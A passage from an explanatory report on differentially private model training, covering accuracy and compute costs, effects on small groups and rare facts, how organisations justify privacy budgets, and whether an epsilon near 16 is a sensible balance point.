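| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, AI articles | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

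The VaultGemma Team concludes that models trained privately today are about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The loss is largest on trivia, which depends on particular facts. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although those articles were written after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

The comparison with Gemma 3 slightly overstates the accuracy lost to the noise, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. No model trained without noise matches VaultGemma exactly in both size and data. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's data but has twice as many parameters, was correct on 49.4% of claims about AI and 50.3% of those about science, so the conclusion is the same with either model.

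VaultGemma's settings show how much averaging such a model requires. It has a billion weights and was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches averaging 518,000 sequences. The total noise in an update therefore has a length of about 19,000, while the signal's length is at most 518,000. With the same multiplier and batches of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be at least 19 times longer than the signal.

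*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) studies how to choose such settings. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict how good a larger model will be. The private version adds a term for the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. This ratio depends on the privacy budget, the computing budget and the amount of data. Increasing ε and the batch size together lowers it steadily and predictably, but increasing only one can help little. With a small batch, extra ε helps little because the multiplier is near its floor, and with a very large batch, extra computing helps little. The VaultGemma Team used an improved version of these laws to predict its model's final error to within 1%.

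The laws imply that a developer who moved from ε = 2 to 16 without adding compute would gain less accuracy than the change in ε suggests. The VaultGemma Team released its model at only one budget, so we don't know how much accuracy a budget of 16 would have recovered.

### The cost in computing

Private training takes a lot of computation because it uses large batches. VaultGemma's run used 2,048 of Google's specialised chips for 100,000 updates, each combining 64 rounds of gradient calculations. The chips processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches feasible. The shorter sequences limit how much text the model can use at once.

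Image models have the same problem on a smaller scale. For their best CIFAR-10 result, De and colleagues used 16,384 images per update and 32 altered copies of each, or about 524,000 gradients, compared with 256 in their starting version. On ImageNet, the computation required limited them to a very small search for good settings, so the method may be able to exceed their 32.4% accuracy at that budget.

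A developer can therefore often improve accuracy by using more computing power instead of a larger ε. An organisation with too few chips to do this may choose a budget near 16.

### Smaller groups and rarer facts

Average accuracy can also hide larger losses for small groups. In a batch of 1,000 examples, a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 10 examples. Its summed gradient is therefore at most about 10 times the clipping norm, even if all its gradients point the same way, while the noise stays the same. Clipping adds to the disadvantage if the model performs poorly on the group and its gradients are large, because larger gradients are scaled down more.

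The model can learn more about the group only if the data includes more of its members or the privacy budget is larger. Adding data about other people does not help. By the rule given earlier, ten times as much data cuts the noise in the average gradient to a tenth, but if the group has not grown, its share of the average also falls to a tenth.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared their X-ray classifiers across men, women and three age bands. The table shows how many points the AUC fell for each group between training with no noise and training at ε ≤ 1.

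| Starting weights | Average loss | Loss in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Labelled photographs | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Unlabelled web images | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| X-rays | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| X-rays, with DP-SGD | 7.3 | 9.3 |

With three of the five sets of starting weights, the worst-served group lost 0.8 to 3.1 points more than the average. With the other two, the losses were about equal. The worst-served group was usually patients aged 70 or over. For the model that started from X-rays, the gap between the best and worst age bands was 3.9 points without noise and 4.4 at ε ≤ 1, so most of the inequality was there before noise was added. That model did better on its worst group than any other private model. Good starting weights therefore reduced both the average loss and the unequal part of it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported these group results only at the strictest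 budget, so the results don't show how much of the extra loss would remain at 16.

Noise also makes it harder for a model to learn facts that appear rarely in the training data. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about fictional subjects and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 and below it learned none.

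A budget of 16 falls between the last two settings, so the model would probably have learned only the most frequent facts, if any. Private training should stop a model from learning something that appears in one record. Here the noise also kept the model from learning a fact repeated 900 times over a training run, which is unlikely to be private to one person. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough.

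## Why budgets near 16 are chosen and whether 16 is a balance point

Most organisations that explain their privacy budget start from the accuracy they need or from what others have done, and few start from how much privacy loss a person should have to accept. Some practitioners treat a budget between 10 and 16 as a balance point that gives useful results and still stops real attacks. The evidence supports such budgets for particular systems, but it does not support 16, or any other single number, for systems in general.

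### The reasons organisations give

Khavkin and Toch searched Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library. They added company posts and blogs because some deployed systems are not described in any academic paper. They found 307 items and kept 140 after removing duplicates and sources with too little detail: 17 on how to choose parameters, 81 academic studies and 42 on deployments. The survey's findings about practice rest on the 42 deployment sources, of which 32 concern companies and 10 concern governments or non-profit organisations.

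The median ε in academic studies was 0.1, far below the medians of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits. These medians are hard to compare because Khavkin and Toch converted budgets for continuing data collection to a daily figure where they could, but left one-off releases as they were. Many of the company budgets are therefore daily, and someone who sends data at ε = 2.7 a day reaches a total of about 16 in six days. The academic median is low partly because researchers often work with small, fixed datasets and by convention test strict values.

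Khavkin and Toch also recorded the reason each source gave for its choice.

| Reason given | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic studies (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Assertion without support | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Precedent or common practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Tuning privacy against accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A fixed accuracy or privacy requirement | 5 | 4 | 5 |
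| Policy, law or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A quarter of the companies gave no reason for their choice of budget. Three quarters of the academic studies gave either no reason or a bare assertion, such as that ε ≤ 1 "seems reasonable".

Organisations with a fixed accuracy requirement choose a budget that meets it. Recurve wanted an error of about 1% in its electricity statistics, which led to an epsilon of 6.8 a day. Google needed an error of about 3% for its city-level travel estimates to be useful, which led to an epsilon of 2 a week.

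Precedent is a weaker reason because it can be circular. Apple defended its values as consistent with those researchers had proposed. Israel's Ministry of Health, which published synthetic birth records, aimed for a total budget below 10 after consulting a blog that lists earlier releases. The ministry's figure is now a precedent for the next organisation that uses such a list, whether or not the budgets on it were well justified.

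The policy reasons include Microsoft's internal limit of 4 over six months. The US Census Bureau has described the choice of settings for its 2020 census data as mainly a policy decision that weighed its duty to publish good statistics against its duty of confidentiality. None of the explanations that Khavkin and Toch quote is a reason for choosing 16 in particular.

Budgets sometimes shrink between research and product. Google tested the software behind its Trends service at ε = 6, then deployed it at ε = 2 for each search query. It also limited each user to one contribution per query and left out any query with fewer than 50 users. But the budget applies to each query separately, so a person whose searches count towards eight different queries has a total ε of 16.

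### The case for a balance point

There are four arguments for a budget near 16. Results at that level are often accurate enough to use. Apple, LinkedIn and the Census Bureau have all used budgets of about that size. Most measured attacks on models with budgets between 8 and 50 did little better than guessing. And a much stricter budget can add so much noise that the model learns nothing, which protects people's data but leaves the model useless.

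The likely alternatives to a large budget strengthen the last point. Ted observes in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that organisations rarely keep the data to themselves when a differentially private prototype fails. They fall back on older techniques such as k-anonymity, which blurs the data until every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Those techniques put no limit on what an attacker can learn, so in differential-privacy terms their budget is infinite. John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, told Ted that the first step is "to go from infinite to bounded privacy loss", after which an organisation can work on lowering it.

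Ted adds that a large budget is easier to repair than k-anonymity. If someone finds a practical attack on a system with ε = 16, the operator can lower ε until the formal guarantee blocks it. With k-anonymity, an attack that subtracts one table from another works as well against k = 30 as against k = 20, so the operator has to redesign the whole scheme. Lowering ε helps a system that releases new data every month, but it can't protect datasets or model weights that are already public, because nobody can add noise to copies that other people have downloaded.

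Ted's argument is a good reason to prefer a finite budget over no budget at all. It applies equally well to budgets of 8, 16 or 40, so a claim that 16 is a balance point needs evidence specific to budgets near 16.

### A heart-disease model at ε = 13.4

Tertulino and Alencar (2026) offer evidence of this kind in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*. They simulated five hospitals that jointly train a small neural network to sort patients into high and low risk of heart disease, based on age, two blood pressure readings, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Each hospital trains on its own records with DP-SGD and sends only the update to a central server. The server averages the updates across hospitals and over successive rounds, so some of the random noise cancels out.

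Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who are high-risk) with recall (the share of high-risk patients whom the model flags). A perfect model scores 1. All the budgets use δ = 10^-5.

| Noise multiplier | ε | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 80.5 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 6.6 | 0.65 |

This looks like a balance point because doubling the budget from 6.6 to 13.4 gained 13 points, while a further sixfold increase gained only 3. Tertulino and Alencar call the range from 10 to 15 an operational "sweet spot" and describe budgets above 20 as weak. A budget of 16 falls between those ranges, so even they do not endorse it.

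Tertulino and Alencar's figures are also inconsistent. They report a precision of 79% and a recall of 78% for the model without noise, which give an F1 score of about 0.785, not 0.84. If the precision and recall are right, the noise at ε = 13.4 barely lowered the F1 score. The six-point loss from privacy in the study's abstract holds only if 0.84 is right, in which case at least one of the other two figures is wrong.

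Tertulino and Alencar generated 30,000 patient records by computer and labelled them with fixed rules, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140. Applying those rules directly would score 1 without training a model. The experiment therefore measures how well a network recovers known rules despite noise. It doesn't show whether the network would predict heart disease in real patients, and Tertulino and Alencar agree that the framework needs testing on hospital data.

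The budget does not protect all patients equally. The calculation assumes that every hospital has 6,000 records, but the simulated hospitals have between 1,270 and 13,130. A batch of 32 is a larger share of a small hospital's data, so each of its patients takes part in training more often. The Gaussian approximation for a whole training run, described earlier, gives an ε of about 11 for a hospital with 6,000 records, about 7 for the largest hospital and about 30 for the smallest. The smallest is the geriatric centre, so the oldest patients get protection that would count as weak on the study's own scale.

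Tertulino and Alencar assume that a budget of 10 to 15 prevents reconstruction and that one above 20 leaves a model open to membership inference. They ran no attacks, and the attack results in earlier sections show no such threshold.

The precedents they cite do not fit the case. They describe Apple's keyboard as using ε ≈ 8 for on-device learning, but that figure covers a single noisy report of a new word, which Apple collects as telemetry. The census value of 17.14 covers published population tables. They cite a 2014 textbook for the census figure, but the book predates the 2020 census. They support the claim that practitioners widely accept the "sweet spot" with only the same textbook and a 2016 paper on federated learning.

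One of the study's results is evidence against a fixed balance point. At the same ε of 13.4, the model scored 0.72 with ordinary averaging on the server and 0.78 with the better method. The six-point gain from changing the server's software is as large as the loss the study attributes to the noise. The budget at which accuracy recovers therefore depends on the engineering, and another team with larger batches or a pretrained model might find that it is 3 or 30.

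### Testing the premises

The precedents near 16 are misleading for a trained model in two opposite ways. Apple's budget renewed every day, so a developer who spends 16 once on a whole training run gives much stronger protection over time. But Apple's noise was local, so it also protected people against the company. By Cyffers's rule of thumb, if n people each add noise that satisfies a local ε, the combined result satisfies a central ε of roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 people and a local ε of 16, the published result would have a central ε far below 1. A central budget of 16 can therefore give much weaker protection against the public than the Apple figure that supposedly justifies it.

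The census tables and LinkedIn's reports use central noise, but they are simple counts, and the documented budgets for trained models are mostly lower. A deployment shows only that an organisation accepted a risk. Showing that the risk was small would require a record of attempted attacks, which the lists of deployments do not contain.

The premise about accuracy holds for some tasks but not others. Published counts and the ImageNet classifier with public pretraining would gain little accuracy from a budget above ε = 16, while the soybean models still learned almost nothing at ε = 10.

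A strict budget does not always make a model useless. The chest X-ray classifiers pretrained on other X-rays worked well at ε ≤ 1. Tertulino and Alencar expect a medical model to do no better than guessing at an ε below 1, but the lowest budget they tried was 6.6.

If a task has a clear point beyond which a larger budget gains little accuracy, that is a good reason to stop there. The exposure at that point may still be unacceptable, though, because an attacker's chances do not level off at the same place.

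The best argument for large budgets is that measured attacks fail, and Ted relies on it too. He concedes that someone may find a better attack later, as Ilić and colleagues already have for fine-tuned language models. At ε = 1 a better attack could gain almost nothing, but at ε = 16 the limit for one Gaussian release is still 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Anyone who relies on the difference between that limit and today's attack results is assuming that attackers won't find much better methods while the model remains available.

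### The critics

Frank McSherry sharply criticized Apple's budget. "Anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee," he told Wired. He called a value of 14 per day "relatively pointless" and compared Apple's safeguards to handcuffs made of tissue paper. He was criticizing a local budget that renewed every day, so his criticism applies only in part to a central budget of 16 that a developer spends once. But his general standard, an ε limit of about 1, would rule out at least half of the company deployments in Khavkin and Toch's survey.

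Specialists in synthetic data have questioned whether a large ε means anything. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy researchers to score 11 statements in three rounds. After each round they saw the group's answers and could change their scores. They agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and that synthetic data made with differential privacy needs the same tests as any other synthetic data. Two of the 13 were uncertain, and the main objection was that "small" would be a fairer condition than "close to 0". Researchers disagree about what counts as small, and Pilgram and colleagues cite studies that treat 1, 4 or anything below 10 as reasonable.

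The panel's statement is too strong for systems whose noise is known. With Gaussian noise and a stated δ, an ε of 16 has a definite meaning because it translates into the 43% limit above. The panel is right, however, that only testing helps determine how far a real attack on a complicated system will fall short of that limit.

Testing still requires a judgement about how much attack success is acceptable, and the experts who doubted ε could not agree on a threshold. Pilgram and colleagues asked the panel about a pass mark of 0.2 for membership inference, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was the only one of the 11 statements on which the panel settled on "uncertain". Some experts objected to any default value, and others saw too little evidence for this one.

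The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues at Google does offer thresholds for trained models. It describes a guarantee as strong when ε is at most 1, reasonable when ε is at most 10, and weak or close to no formal protection when ε is above 10. It advises developers to add other evidence, such as audits, before releasing models in the last group. Tertulino and Alencar's balanced range therefore starts where Google's weakest tier does. However, the Google tiers describe the strength of the formal guarantee, while the medical scale mainly describes how well the model works.

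### Whether the number is the problem

Cyffers thinks that both sides pay too much attention to the value of ε. She argues that privacy risk is hard to judge by any method, citing Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex together identified 87% of people in the 1990 US census, although each seems harmless by itself. She compares ε with a classifier's accuracy. Most people could not work out what accuracy a medical test needs, but nobody concludes that accuracy is a bad measure.

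Cyffers warns that complaints about ε can push organisations towards weaker methods and lead them to put off differential privacy altogether. She would shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy.

Fixating on small values also causes trouble, because developers can reach a small ε by weakening the guarantee in other ways. They can protect one record instead of everything a person contributed, trust a server they previously did not trust, or protect only the label of each record. For example, if a model predicts income from demographic details, the budget might cover the income but not the details. Each change lowers the reported ε while leaving people no safer. Cyffers therefore argues that what a budget covers, and for how long, matters more than its exact value. She uses Apple's budget of 16 a day as an example of "privacy-washing", because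 a few days of use would leave no meaningful guarantee.

If a system still needs a large ε after honest accounting, Cyffers recommends looking for a better algorithm, such as one that shuffles reports or samples people at random. If every algorithm needs a large budget, she concludes that private learning has not yet succeeded on that task. The developer may still use the noise, provided nobody advertises it as a full privacy guarantee. Private learning may never succeed on some tasks because an accurate model must predict the same information the budget is meant to hide, such as which advertisement each person will click.

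She argues convincingly that the privacy unit and the trusted parties should come first, and much of the confusion about 16 comes from ignoring them. Her advice to care only about the order of magnitude of ε works less well in this range. Budgets of 8 and 16 have the same order of magnitude, but with one Gaussian release, a worst-case attacker can find more than five times as many members at 16 as at 8, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

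### Choosing a budget without starting from a number

Ted describes a procedure for a developer whose first ε looks too large. In his invented example, a hospital group wants to publish a model that predicts how long patients will stay, and the model is useful only at ε = 42.

1. **Recalculate the privacy loss.** Better composition methods may show that the same training run satisfies a smaller ε. In the example it falls to 21, with no change to the model.
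2. **Break the figure down.** The 21 covers everything about one patient. Each hospital visit has an ε of 7, and each diagnosis has 2. Three quarters of patients made only one visit, so 7 is also their total.
3. **Attack the model.** A serious attempt by specialists can expose errors in the software and give an idea of the practical risk.
4. **Compare the alternatives and decide.** The developer weighs the remaining risk against the benefit of the model and against what the organisation would otherwise publish.

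Organisations have used parts of this procedure. The Census Bureau attacked its own data, and the results influenced its decision to adopt differential privacy and the settings it chose. LinkedIn used an attack to set the noise in the statistics it shows people about their posts. One concern with the breakdown by visit is that the patients who still have an ε of 21 in Ted's example are the 10% with the most visits, and in a real hospital those are likely to be among the sickest.

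Another approach, which Pathiraja and Reiter also take, is to decide how much success a worst-case attacker may have and derive the budget from that. Suppose a hospital decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members should find at most 1% of members. Rearranging the Gaussian trade-off curve gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.01) − Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −2.33 + 3.09 = 0.76.

For a single release, the noise multiplier is then 1/0.76, or 1.31, and the exact formula gives ε ≈ 3.2 at δ = 10^-5. The table below shows the same calculation for other tolerances. The last column is for an attacker who searches a population in which one person in 100 is a member.

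| Members found at 0.1% false positives | μ | Noise multiplier | ε at δ = 10^-5 | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 | 1.31 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 5% | 1.45 | 0.69 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 10% | 1.81 | 0.55 | 8.8 | 50% |
| 25% | 2.42 | 0.41 | 12.6 | 72% |
| 43% | 2.91 | 0.34 | 16 | 81% |

The last column may be the easiest to discuss with non-statisticians. A hospital could decide, for instance, that an accusation should never be more likely true than false, which at this false-positive rate requires an ε of at most about 8.8. The risk rises steadily down the table, and nothing special happens at 16. A developer who trains with DP-SGD can apply the same method by using the privacy accountant to find the noise level that keeps the whole run below the chosen curve.

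The developer then trains the model at that noise level and checks whether it is accurate enough. If it is not, more data, larger batches, public pretraining or a smaller set of trainable weights may raise accuracy enough without weakening the privacy guarantee. The organisation raises its tolerance only as a last resort, and it can then state the added risk, such as a rise from 10% to 25% in the share of members exposed. If the developer instead starts from a target accuracy, ε becomes whatever the task needs, and the method sets no upper limit on it.

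People have had little say in the budgets applied to their data. Khavkin and Toch found no system that let people choose their own level of protection. Local noise could in principle allow this, because each phone adds its own noise and could use a budget its owner picked. Khavkin and Toch also note that a budget people would accept from a commercial app might be unacceptable in a census, where taking part is compulsory.

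NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy do not prescribe a universal value of ε. They tell evaluators to read ε together with the privacy unit, and to check for problems that can defeat the guarantee at any ε, such as faulty software, an untrustworthy data collector or poor security for the raw records.
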